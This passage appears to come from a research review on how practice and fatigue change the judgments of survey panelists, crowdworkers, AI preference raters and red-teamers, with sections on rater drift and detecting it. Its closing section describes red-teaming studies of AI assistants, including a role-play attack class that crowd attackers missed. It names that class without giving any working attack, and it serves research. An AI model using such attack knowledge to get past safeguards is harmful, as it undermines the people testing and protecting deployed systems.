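*Panel Conditioning in A Probability-based Longitudinal study* (Kraemer, Silber and colleagues, 2023) compared three groups with different amounts of experience in another German panel. The most experienced members were 6 percentage points more likely to rush through the questionnaire than the least experienced. Even after accounting for this, experienced members needed less time, which the researchers interpret as a gain in efficiency. Experienced members were also more likely to refuse sensitive questions, the opposite of what happened with income in the General Social Survey. But they were no more likely to say "don't know"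 or to avoid answers that led to follow-up questions.

### What carries over to rating AI models

Like panel members, people who rate a model's answers see the same kind of question repeatedly and learn about the subject, so the findings on knowledge probably carry over. A rater who has checked ten answers about antibiotics should be better at spotting a mistake in the eleventh. The effects of the COVID-19 surveys also suggest that a month spent judging medical answers will affect later judgments of medical answers more than judgments of poems. These effects give some support to the worry that red-teaming changes what a worker considers harmful, but they do not show in which direction, since the same surveys made people feel less threatened personally and more concerned in general.

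Like survey respondents, raters can also have a reason to avoid answers that lead to more questions. If marking a reply as harmful opens a form that asks for a category and an explanation, a rater who wants to finish quickly will learn to mark fewer replies as harmful. The evidence that survey respondents avoid follow-up questions in this way is mixed, but raters who are paid a fixed amount per task have more to gain from it. Developers can remove the incentive by making every verdict take the same amount of time.

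Other survey findings have little bearing on rating. Much of the change in survey answers comes from shifts in how willing people are to reveal things about themselves, such as their income or how little they follow the news. A rater who compares two explanations of photosynthesis doesn't have to reveal anything personal.

Raters also repeat their task far more than survey panelists do. Members who joined Pew's panel in 2014 had taken an average of 58 surveys by October 2020, while Prolific raters give hundreds or thousands of judgments, often on consecutive days. Since conditioning seems to be stronger when interviews are closer together, survey results may understate it in raters. They also can't show whether the effect levels off after 50 judgments or is still growing after 5,000.

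Differences in pay and feedback make the survey evidence an even less reliable guide to how raters behave. Surveys generally pay people the same amount whatever opinion they give, and nobody tells them afterwards that their opinion was wrong. But raters may lose work if they disagree too often with the developer or with other raters, and some get regular corrections, so they have a reason to learn which answers the client wants.

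A small shift can matter when two models are close. If experience made raters 5 percentage points more likely to choose one model's style, that model would appear to beat an equally popular one 55% to 45%. Under Lee's rule, about 1,050 independent judgments would be enough to detect that gap.

The survey designs are easier to apply to raters than the results are. A developer can randomly assign raters to heavier or lighter workloads, then give everyone the same test items. It can also compare new and experienced raters on the same items, counting only newcomers who go on to stay as long as the experienced raters had. Developers have an advantage over survey researchers because a stored model answer doesn't change between March and June, whereas the public's knowledge of a pension foundation does.

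If the two groups disagree, the developer still has to decide which to believe. The experienced raters may well be right when checking medical facts, but the newcomers' answers are probably a better guide to what people will think the first time they use a chatbot.

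## Practised participants in crowdwork experiments

Psychology experiments on Mechanical Turk resemble rating work more closely than household surveys do. Participants do short tasks for small payments, and Anthropic recruited many of its early raters on the same site. The median worker reported taking part in about 160 academic studies in the previous month (Stewart, Chandler and Paolacci, 2017, *Crowdsourcing Samples in Cognitive Science*).

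Researchers call participants non-naive if they have met the same or similar study materials before. Non-naivety is narrower than general experience of a platform. Someone who has transcribed 10,000 receipts knows how to find well-paid tasks but may never have seen a moral dilemma, and a newcomer may already know a famous puzzle from a newspaper. Non-naivety also differs from inattention, which means not reading the task properly, whether or not it is familiar.

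Experienced workers finish faster, which can look like carelessness. They also become good at passing attention checks, including ones they have never seen, so a worker who passes may be used to being checked rather than paying attention.

### The same experiment twice

The main test of non-naivety is *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes* (Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues, 2015). The researchers went back to people who had completed 12 tasks for Many Labs, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, and gave them the same tasks again a few days, about a week or about a month later. These experiments compare groups who see different versions of a task, so the second time some people got the version they had seen before and others got a different one.

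The differences between the groups shrank. Psychologists often measure such a difference with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two groups' averages by the standard deviation. The Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant* reports that the average d fell from 0.82 to 0.63, a drop of about 23%. The sample size needed to detect an effect is proportional to 1/d², so a researcher would need about 70% more participants to make up for the drop.

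Effects shrank most among people who switched versions. One likely reason is that they carried information over from the first version. An anchoring experiment, for example, might ask one group whether Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet and another whether it is higher than 45,000 feet, then ask everyone to guess its height. Someone who has answered both questions has two anchors, which pull the guess in opposite directions. Boredom could also weaken an effect, but presumably just as much for people who repeated the same version.

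Effects also fell more when less time had passed since the first session, which fits the idea that people remember something from it. Chandler and colleagues suggested practice, further thought about the task, and a motivation to perform in a certain way as possible explanations, but they had no direct evidence of the mechanism.

People were poor judges of their own exposure to earlier studies. Boyes (2016), in *Brain power*, quotes the researchers' warning that asking participants about those studies does not identify everyone who took part, or even those whose behaviour changed especially strongly as a result. A developer that wants raters without prior exposure should therefore check its records rather than rely on a screening question.

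### Experiments that survive repetition

Some experiments seem unaffected by participants' practice. Zwaan, Pecher and colleagues (2017), in *Participant Nonnaiveté and the reproducibility of cognitive psychology*, repeated nine well-known experiments, three each on perception and action, memory, and language. They registered their plans before collecting the data. In one experiment, people press a key to identify the middle letter in a row, and they respond more slowly to AAEAA than to AAAAA. In another, they study a list of related words and then mistakenly recognise a related word that was not on it.

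In each experiment, 160 participants from Mechanical Turk did the same task twice, three or four days apart. Half got the same materials the second time and half got new ones. All nine effects appeared both times, and neither repetition nor the choice of materials weakened them. The researchers had planned to test whether a 25% fall in effect size fitted the data better than no fall, but they dropped that analysis because the effects were, if anything, larger the second time. Forgetting is unlikely to explain the lack of a fall, since Chandler and colleagues saw larger falls after short delays.

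In an experiment on memorising words, participants who saw the same words again recalled more of them. But the effect under study, the advantage of spacing out a word's repetitions, stayed the same.

Zwaan and colleagues point to two features that the nine experiments share. First, their purpose is hard to guess. Someone pressing keys as fast as possible can't easily tell which differences in speed the researcher cares about, and could do little to change them. Second, every participant goes through all the conditions in one session, so nobody who returns gets an unfamiliar version. Because all nine experiments have both features, the results don't show which one protects the effects from repeat participation. Zwaan and colleagues also chose effects already known to be robust, and some participants may have done similar experiments before the first session.

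### A puzzle that most workers have seen

Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test are much easier to improve with practice. The test has three questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents.

People who have seen the Cognitive Reflection Test before do better on it. *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?* (2016) reports that they averaged 2.36 correct answers out of three, compared with 1.48 for everyone else. Exposure may not explain all of that gap. *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test* (Stieger and Reips, 2016) found a similar advantage in a sample of 2,272 people, but those who knew such puzzles were also younger and better educated.

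Woike (2019), in *Upon Repeated Reflection*, looked more closely at what people had learned, in three studies with 3,660 participants in all. The first study randomly gave 1,966 Mechanical Turk workers one of four versions of the bat-and-ball question:

| Version | Correct answer | Gave it | Common wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 cents | 43.5% | 10 cents (53.2%) |
| Asks for the price of the bat | 105 cents | 20.7% | A price for the ball, 5 or 10 cents (56.8%) |
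| Trivial: says the bat costs $1.00 | 10 cents | 83.5% | 5 cents (13.3%) |
| New numbers: $5,000 in total, bat costs $4,000 more | $500 | 36.6% | $1,000 (57.8%) |

The trivial version is a plain subtraction, and about 98% of participants in earlier studies solved similar problems. The workers who answered 5 cents had apparently recognised the famous puzzle and given its solution. They had completed far more tasks on the site (d = 0.8) and responded faster than those who answered correctly. They can't have read the question carefully, but a newcomer who read it just as carelessly would probably have given the correct answer, 10 cents.

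On the original question, by contrast, more experienced workers did better, but only among those who said they had seen the problem before. In that group, the success rate rose to about 80% among the most experienced. Among workers who said the problem was new to them, the rate was about the same however many tasks they had done. If their memories are roughly right, the improvement came from exposure to this puzzle rather than general experience of the site.

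In a second study, 700 workers averaged 1.93 correct answers on the three original questions and 1.60 on three versions with new numbers. Woike concludes that the improvement came partly from mindless memorisation and partly from understanding. Members of a commercial panel run by the survey company Qualtrics, who had probably seen the test less often, got the bat-and-ball question right only 11.7% of the time. Woike writes in the abstract that Mechanical Turk workers did not do better, which contradicts the paper's own results. The workers and the panel members may have differed in other ways, so exposure may not explain the whole gap.

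Repetition alone may teach people little. Woike describes an experiment by Raoelison and De Neys in which 62 people worked through 110 problems, including 50 variants of the bat-and-ball question. Thirty-eight of them got the variants wrong from start to finish, 14 got them right throughout, and only 10 improved.

A test can still be useful after people have practised it. Several studies that Woike reviews found that scores rose with exposure but still predicted related abilities about as well as before. In one, people's first and last scores correlated at 0.81. A test of rater skill might likewise still rank raters correctly once they were all familiar with it, although their scores would no longer be comparable with a newcomer's.

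### Experienced and new workers side by side

Robinson and colleagues compared workers who met researchers' usual entry requirements with workers who had completed fewer than 50 tasks. Both groups took the Cognitive Reflection Test and completed three short experiments (the trolley dilemma, a framing experiment and the Mount Everest question). In the trolley dilemma, people say whether they would sacrifice one person to save five, either by turning a trolley onto another track or by pushing a bystander in front of it. In the framing experiment, people read about the same public health programmes in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. Each pair of figures in the table lists experienced workers first.

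| Task and measure | Had seen it before (first study) | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test, correct out of three | 75%, 28% | 2.01, 1.28 | 2.03, 0.83 |
| Trolley dilemma, gap between versions | 64%, 14% | 48, 74 points | 48, 61 points |
| Framing, gap between versions | 32%, 2% | 29, 31 points | 32, 36 points |
| Mount Everest, Cohen's d | 6%, 3% | 1.36, 1.30 | 1.04, 0.93 |

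Experienced workers differed most clearly from the others on the two tasks they most often recognised. One of these was the trolley dilemma, where the difference was statistically significant only in the first study, which was more than twice as large as the second. Framing affected both groups about equally, although a third of the experienced workers had seen the problem before, so recognising a task doesn't always change how people respond to it.

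The newcomers weren't careless. They spent about 18 minutes on the first study, compared with 13 for the experienced workers, and answered a personality questionnaire more consistently. About four fifths of each group passed all four attention checks. In the second study, the experienced workers did better on the checks (91% against 79%), which may reflect practice at passing them. The groups also differed in ways unrelated to practice (in the first study, 48% of the experienced workers were Democrats, compared with 31% of the newcomers), so these comparisons are weaker evidence than those of Chandler and colleagues, who tested the same people twice.

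### What this predicts for rating work

Practice should matter most when raters can work out what a study is testing or recognise a trick in it, and least when they make quick perceptual judgments, such as which of two synthetic voices sounds clearer. This is an extrapolation, because none of these experiments asked people to judge AI models.

Spotting a planted error is the rating task most like the bat-and-ball question. If a developer puts a false date into an otherwise good answer to see whether raters notice, a rater who has missed one such error will probably check dates from then on. The detection rate will rise, and it will overstate how often an ordinary user, who isn't expecting a trap, would catch the mistake. Some workers gave the famous answer to the trivial question, which suggests that practice could also lead raters to mark a correct answer as wrong because it resembles an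 earlier trap.

The developer can measure both effects by mixing in new kinds of error and correct answers that look like old traps. Raters who catch the old kinds of error but miss the new ones have learned the traps. If they catch both, they have probably become better at checking, which may be what the developer wants.

Practice should have less effect on how raters choose the more helpful of two answers. There is usually no trick to recognise, and the rater sees both answers at once, much as participants saw every condition in the experiments whose results held when people took part again. If practice makes a rater stricter about both models by the same amount, the comparison between them may not change, just as the advantage of spaced repetition did not change in the memory experiment.

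Raters judge model answers slowly and deliberately, which gives them time to think about what the client wants. Stewart, Chandler and Paolacci describe a series of economic games on Mechanical Turk in which workers' intuitive choices shifted over time from cooperation towards the choice that is best according to game theory. Raters might similarly shift towards longer or more cautious answers if they come to believe that the developer prefers them. Hiding which model wrote each answer helps only until raters learn to recognise a model's style.

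Judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text depends on noticing telltale signs, so familiarity with AI writing should help a great deal. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025) provides some direct evidence. Participants classified articles, stated their confidence and explained their decisions. Those who rarely or never used language models did badly and were overconfident. Five people who often used them for writing did extremely well, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

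The researchers chose those five for their high performance, so the result shows how good some frequent users can be but is weak evidence about the average one. The five also gained their experience by writing with chatbots, not by labelling texts repeatedly, and the signs they relied on may not work on newer models.

Raters who compare chatbot answers all day probably gain much the same familiarity. This could bias a study that compares a model's answers with human-written ones, because practised raters may recognise which answers the model wrote and let that affect their judgments. A developer can check for this by asking raters, after they have chosen, which answer they think a person wrote. A study of whether the general public would think a person wrote a text should include people who seldom use chatbots.

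## Learning, fatigue and drift in labelling work

Suppose a company's raters mark 30% of a chatbot's answers as harmful in March and 20% in June. The chatbot may have improved or the raters may have become more lenient, and the two percentages can't settle which. Rater drift means any change over time in how a rater judges comparable items. It and the changes that look like it have at least five causes:

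| Cause | Judgments change with | What happens when raters judge the same items again |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the task | Number of items judged, quickly at first | Fewer mistakes, and the gain survives a break |
| Learning what the quality check rewards | Number of checks and corrections received | Better results on items that look like the checks, but not on others |
| Fatigue | Position within a session | Less careful verdicts late in the session, with recovery after a break |
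| Getting used to a model's style | Number of answers read in that style | Verdicts move on items in that style and stay put on others |
| New items or guidelines | Calendar date, for all raters at once | No change if only the items are new; a jump on that date if the guidelines are |

A company that misidentifies why a rater's labels have changed will choose the wrong remedy. For example, it might prescribe rest, which helps with fatigue, when the rater has actually learned to please the reviewers.

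### Telling the causes apart

Showing answers in random order is the simplest way to avoid mistaking a change in the answers for a change in the rater. If raters see answers in the order the company collected them, the later ones may come from a newer model, and an improvement in the model will look like a change in the rater. In a random order, early and late answers are alike on average, so a trend in the ratings from early to late comes from the rater.

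In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) found that labels in three crowdsourced datasets depended partly on the preceding item. A poor item can push the next score up or down. Giving each rater a different random order prevents an item from always following the same neighbour, which spreads these effects across items.

A hidden repeat is an item shown to the same rater again later under a new identifier, mixed in with new items. If the label changes, the change must come from the rater, but it may not be drift. Suppose a rater calls borderline answers harmful with probability p each time. Even if p stays constant, the two labels will differ on 2p(1 − p) of the repeats, which is 48% at p = 0.6. If the rater becomes much more lenient and p falls to 0.4 between the two labellings, the labels will differ on 52% of the repeats, only slightly more than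 without drift.

The direction of the changes is much more informative. If p stays at 0.6, 24% of repeats change from harmful to harmless and 24% change the other way. If p falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the figures are 36% and 16%. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data, compares the number of changes in each direction. A project that reports only the share of unchanged labels can miss a large drift.

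Asking raters to judge the same items again takes time and money, and the extra work can make them careless or tired (*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, 2020). Raters may also recognise an item and repeat their earlier verdict from memory, which makes them seem more consistent than they are.

Anchor items extend the idea to different months and different raters. Suppose the company had mixed the same 100 stored answers into the work in both March and June, and raters had marked 30% of them harmful in March and 27% in June. If the stored answers were typical of the rest, about 3 points of the 10-point fall would have come from the raters and 7 from the chatbot. The company would also need anchors from the new chatbot, because ratings of old answers don't measure how raters have adapted to its style.

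Anchors alone don't separate the effects of practice from those of other changes over time. If all the raters start in March, they all have three months' experience in June, and a change of guidelines that month will look like an effect of practice. Staggered starting dates solve this, provided there are several newcomers. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) illustrates the problem with having only one. A new rater joined for the third round and marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while the two returning raters marked 30.0% and 24.7%. The returning raters may have narrowed their idea of stigma with practice, or the newcomer may have had a broader one from the start.

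Hidden checks of a kind raters have not seen before, such as the new kinds of planted error mentioned earlier, show whether they have learned the task or only how to pass the quality check.

### Practice and tiredness in the same session

Learning and fatigue often happen together and can cancel each other out. Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018), in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, summarise earlier crowdwork studies in which labels became more reliable towards the end of a session, while the time per item dropped rapidly at first and then levelled off. In their own analysis, they ignored the later labels of people who had labelled many items, to keep fatigue from affecting the results.

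Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, measured the effect of practice on 25 raters, of whom ten were psychologists or communication experts and the rest were teachers, parents and adolescents. The raters labelled AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Each rater labelled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others over two weeks, then the first 30 again from scratch, so those 30 were in effect anchor items.

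The average time per dialogue fell from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes. Practice also seems to have made the experts more thorough. For each dialogue, they listed an average of 2.28 possible consequences of giving in to the influence the first time and 3.27 the second time, while the average for the other groups rose only from 2.45 to 2.51. But agreement between raters about which persuasion techniques a dialogue contained hardly improved, from 0.319 to 0.327 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

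Some of the gain may come from reading the same dialogues twice. The raters also attended a question-and-answer session after the first 30 dialogues, which could have changed how they worked. Memory can't explain all of the extra speed, because the raters also got faster over the new dialogues in between. A second set of 30 comparable dialogues, used only at the end, would have made it possible to tell whether the fuller answers came from practice or from familiarity with the dialogues.

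Fatigue is harder to establish than people often assume. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) identified nine raters in CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which people sorted small pictures into ten categories, who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. The researchers selected these nine because of their decline, so the result doesn't show how common such declines are. In a large group, chance alone would produce a few declines and a few improvements of that size.

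Mou and colleagues also cite a 2020 study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Specificity, the share of healthy cases that readers correctly clear, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If fatigue affected raters in the same way, they would flag more harmless answers as the session went on. But a bored rater might just as easily flag fewer to finish sooner, so a company can't correct for fatigue without measuring whether it makes its own raters flag more or less.

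### Seven batches of tweets

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (May 2026), Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues had three students, all native speakers of Setswana, label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets over about ten weeks. Nearly all of the final labels were positive, negative or neutral. After a training round, the students labelled seven batches of 500 tweets. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last.

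Meanwhile, the students' runs of identical labels grew longer, from an average of 1.4–1.5 tweets in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The rise was clear in two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as labelling on autopilot.

Run lengths also depend on the mix of tweets, however. If tweets arrive in random order and a rater judges each one on its merits, the average run is about

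1 / (1 − Σp²),

where p is the share of each label. The final dataset is 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives 1.62. A batch with 6% positive tweets and the rest split evenly would give 1.80 with no loss of concentration at all. Shuffling each student's labels within a batch and recalculating the runs would show whether the real ones are longer than the mix explains.

Labelling speed was a poor warning sign of falling agreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but the students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth batches (from 0.82 to 0.64), after their speed had levelled off. Longer tweets don't explain the drop either, because agreement was nearly the same for short tweets (0.77) and long ones (0.73).

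The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 on the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 on the 2,148 tweets where the gap was more than a day. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time share a context and a level of energy, and that coursework deadlines later led the students to work at different times.

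That explanation is plausible but hard to separate from the others. The gaps were longest in the last batches, when the students had also done the most work and may have lost interest. Three people who label the same tweet within a minute may also be sitting together, and if they sometimes conferred, their agreement would be near-perfect. We also can't tell from falling agreement which students changed. Hiding a few dozen repeated tweets in each batch would have shown whether each student was still applying the same standard.

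### When the task changes and the raters don't

Small changes to a labelling screen can produce differences as large as those in many reports of drift. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 American raters to five versions of a task. All five groups labelled the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and each rater labelled up to 50.

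| Version of the task | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

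A company that switched from the first version to the fourth in June would see the rate of hate speech rise by 6.7 points, and might conclude that its raters had become stricter. Models trained on the five sets of labels also made different predictions, so the switch would affect the trained system too.

In the last two versions, raters found less of whichever category came second. Kern and colleagues suggest that tired raters gave worse labels in the second half, which would explain why their models had more trouble predicting offensive language there. They also describe a 2022 study by Beck and colleagues in which raters answered both questions about one tweet before moving to the next. Raters marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second. A person doesn't tire much between two screens about the same tweet, so fatigue can't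 be the only reason order matters. Someone who has already called a tweet offensive may feel less need to call it hateful as well.

### Growing used to a style, or growing tired of it

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, October 2026) examines how judgments of one habit of AI writing change with exposure, although it concerns annoyance with a phrase and not a choice between answers. The phrase is "rather than", which research papers on language processing used about seven times as often in 2026 as in 2019. Recent GPT models use it even more. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses as annoying, legitimate or unsure, without knowing which papers the sentences came from.

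Two raters labelled items in two batches on different days. In each batch, 40 early items reappeared later as hidden repeats. The first rater kept 61 of 80 labels and the second kept 67, and most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". The first rater changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which shows little sign of drift in one direction. The second changed two to "annoying" and none away from it, too few to judge.

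Each repeat was in the same batch as its original, so the repeats could not detect a change between batches. The second rater found 5.6% of the phrases from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, with no trend within either batch. The two batches contained different items, but the increase suggests that this rater's standard may have shifted between the two days. Repeating some first-batch items in the second batch would have tested that directly.

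The first rater reported growing more annoyed by the phrase as the work went on, but this rater's figures for 2026 papers were almost identical in the two batches (11.5% and 11.6%). They rose to 17.9% in a set labelled later, which fits growing irritation but could also reflect differences in the sentences. The rater's impression was therefore not enough to establish drift. Both raters had expected the 2026 papers to annoy them more, so they may not be typical readers.

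Psychological research suggests that such effects could go in either direction. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite studies in which people come to like things they see repeatedly, and others in which this liking weakens and reverses after many exposures. Raters might therefore like a chatbot's favourite phrase more for a few weeks and then find it annoying.

The mix of items can also change a rater's standard. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite 2018 experiments by Levari and colleagues, in which people widened a category as examples of it became rarer, even after warnings and with incentives to avoid doing so. If a chatbot improves and harmful answers become scarce, raters may start to flag milder ones. The reported rate of harm would then fall more slowly than the real one. Anchor items would reveal the stricter standard, but a company might wrongly attribute it to the raters' experience. Adding stored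 examples to keep the share of clearly harmful items constant should prevent this change in standard.

### Answers that were never stable

A change between two answers counts as drift only if the rater had a settled standard to begin with. The PRISM rater mentioned earlier scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Someone with no view about a greeting could give those scores in any order, so the apparent rise may not be drift. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, connect such cases to Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave essentially random answers when survey researchers asked them the same political questions months apart. Political scientists call these answers non-attitudes.

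Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 PRISM cases in which one person gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like misreadings, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. The classification depends partly on the researchers' view of which exchanges deserve an opinion, so the exact split is debatable.

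They also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 raters scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version of it. Across three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a company couldn't avoid it by recruiting different kinds of people.

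The less consistent half of raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A company that dismisses raters for inconsistency therefore also changes which prompts are labelled harmful.

It isn't clear that the new verdicts are better. A rater who scores almost every prompt close to 100 can't contradict themselves by much, so part of the link between consistency and severity may arise simply because severe raters' scores are close together. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters this way improves a reward model.

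To separate drift from instability, a project needs raters to judge the same items again after a short interval, such as an hour, and a long one, such as three months. The rater has no time to change in an hour, so reversals at that point show instability, while those after three months show the same instability plus any drift. If a rater reverses 30% of verdicts at both intervals, with as many reversals in each direction, there is no sign of drift. If the rater reverses 5% after an hour and 30% after three months, the rater has probably changed, although some forgetting of earlier verdicts could widen the gap.

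In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment did in the story, but did not repeat the work until months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but changed many of the labels in every myth. The changes followed a pattern, with both readings going through much the same functions but starting them one step apart. The expert may have drifted, or may never have had a firm rule for where a function begins. A repeat within the first week would have helped to tell which.

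More concrete questions can get steadier answers. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scored how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale, then scored some of the pairs again, in reverse order, after a substantial delay. Every repeated score was within one point of the original. Agreement within one point is a lenient standard, because a rater choosing randomly between 3 and 4 would meet it, but it rules out swings like those in PRISM.

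### The missing experiment on preference raters

No published study appears to have randomly assigned preference raters to more or less exposure and then compared their judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say companies should audit for possible changes in a rater's state, and they propose ways to do it. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest varying how many examples people see before the ones used in the analysis, but their proposal concerns annoyance with a phrase. Nobody has measured conditioning in preference data, so it is inferred from surveys, psychology experiments and other labelling work.

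The inference is safer for speed and for spotting familiar kinds of error than for choosing between two good answers. The evidence doesn't indicate which way experience would shift a rater's choices between good answers.

An experiment would need many raters to detect a modest effect. To have a 90% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference between experienced and new raters in how often they choose one model's answers, it would need about 2,100 independent judgments per group. If each person gives 50 judgments and the correlation ρ between one person's judgments is 0.05, the design effect is 3.45, so each group needs about 7,250 judgments from 145 people. Testing everyone on the same items first would reduce these numbers, since each rater's later judgments could be compared with their own earlier ones. Without that initial test, OpenAI's 40 InstructGPT contractors would have been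 far too few, but the largest public preference datasets each used thousands of raters, which would be enough.

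## Red-teaming with the same attackers

Unlike raters who compare existing answers, red-teamers write half of the conversation, so their habits affect which failures the developer sees at all. Learned skill is also more desirable in red-teaming than in other rating work. Red-teamers do their job better once they have learned to break models, and real attackers practise too, whereas a rater who has learned to spot planted errors no longer resembles an ordinary user.

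The harm from reusing attackers depends on what the developer wants to learn. If they want to estimate how often attacks succeed, reuse reduces the effective sample size, as in any other rating study. When the aim is to list the ways a model can fail, further successes of the same kind add almost nothing after the first.

### Anthropic's 2022 red team

The best documented early case is the red team that Ganguli and colleagues ran. They randomly assigned attackers to AI assistants of three sizes and four types, without telling them which they faced:

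- a plain language model
- the same model with examples of good behaviour in its prompt
- a version that wrote 16 replies and showed the attacker only the two that a reward model scored as least harmful
- a version trained by reinforcement learning to raise that score.

Even with random assignment, the best attackers could by chance be concentrated on one model, especially when about 50 people make most of the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues therefore also fitted a mixed-effects model that estimated how effective each attacker was and adjusted for the platform they came from and how harmful their stated plan was. The main results held. The prompt gave little protection, choosing the best of 16 replies gave the most, and the models trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they got larger.

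The last result, the trend with model size, is less secure than the others, and adjusting for individual attackers can't fix that. The trend appeared in the reward model's scores but not in the attackers' own ratings. The reward model had learned from the same crowd's choices, and reinforcement learning had trained the models to raise its scores. The three reviewers who re-scored 1,000 attacks saw only the largest models, so their ratings can't confirm the trend.

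Practice may also have affected the comparison. Anthropic collected the attacks between November 2021 and June 2022, and it needed data from attacks on the prompted model to build the last two model types. Attackers had therefore probably practised more by the time they faced those two. If practice helped, it made the newer models look less resistant than they were, which strengthens the finding that they were harder to attack. The public data don't include the dates or order of the attacks, so outsiders can't measure the effect.

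Attackers also scored their own success. Leaving out their scores raised agreement on a simple verdict of success or failure only from 0.49 to 0.55. A success rate therefore depends heavily on who defines success. This is less of a problem for a list of failures, because staff can read each conversation and decide for themselves.

### Precision and coverage

A red team can achieve precision without coverage, and vice versa. Precision is how little an estimate would change if the developer repeated the exercise, and coverage is the share of a model's possible failures that the exercise finds.

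Anthropic's staff tested the models informally and found a successful class of attack, based on role-play, that was missing from the crowd's 38,961 attempts. Ganguli and colleagues also saw no attacks on the models' ability to write code, although the models were trained partly on code. The mixed model adjusts for differences in attackers' skill, but it could not have revealed either gap because it uses data only from attacks that people tried.

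Anthropic probably made the coverage worse by paying Mechanical Turk workers by the set. Someone who kept adapting one template earned more per hour than someone who thought of new ideas. Hundreds of variations on a template can give a precise success rate for that template but reveal only one weakness. Specialists in content moderation had advised Anthropic to pay for time instead, and it did so for the reviewers.

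Some gaps come from the instructions, so new attackers who read the same instructions may miss the same things. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, 2026) adapted five real sets of instructions, including Anthropic's, into 45 versions and had an AI attacker follow them. Across 22,500 attacks, very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk led to more successes than descriptions in between. The sizes of these effects may differ for human attackers. The researchers conclude that risk coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery", which fits the 2022 case, where the instructions asked people to make the assistant say offensive and harmful things and nobody tested its code.

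### Why the hundredth attack reveals less

A simple discovery curve shows why adding people can improve coverage more than adding attacks. Suppose a model can fail in 40 ways. Each attacker knows a random 10 of them, and each attack successfully uses one of those 10 at random. After n attacks, one person has revealed an average of

10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

kinds of failure. That is 6.5 after ten attacks and almost all 10 after fifty. The hundredth attack has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of revealing anything new. A second person's first attack has a 75% chance, because 30 of the 40 failures are still unknown. A thousand attacks by one person reveal 10 kinds of failure, whereas ten people making 100 attacks each reveal about 38.

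Real attackers differ from this example in ways that narrow the gap. Newcomers often start with well-known attacks, experienced attackers learn new ones, and some failures may take hours of persistent work to find.

The closest evidence comes from bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws in software. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues studied 35 such programmes in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016). Within one programme, the frequency of a researcher's kth discovery fell roughly as k^(−1.85), so tenth discoveries were about one seventieth as common as first ones. Across all the programmes, they were about one eleventh as common. This suggests researchers who had stopped finding flaws in one company's software could still find them elsewhere. An experienced red-teamer may likewise be more useful on a substantially new model than on a familiar one.

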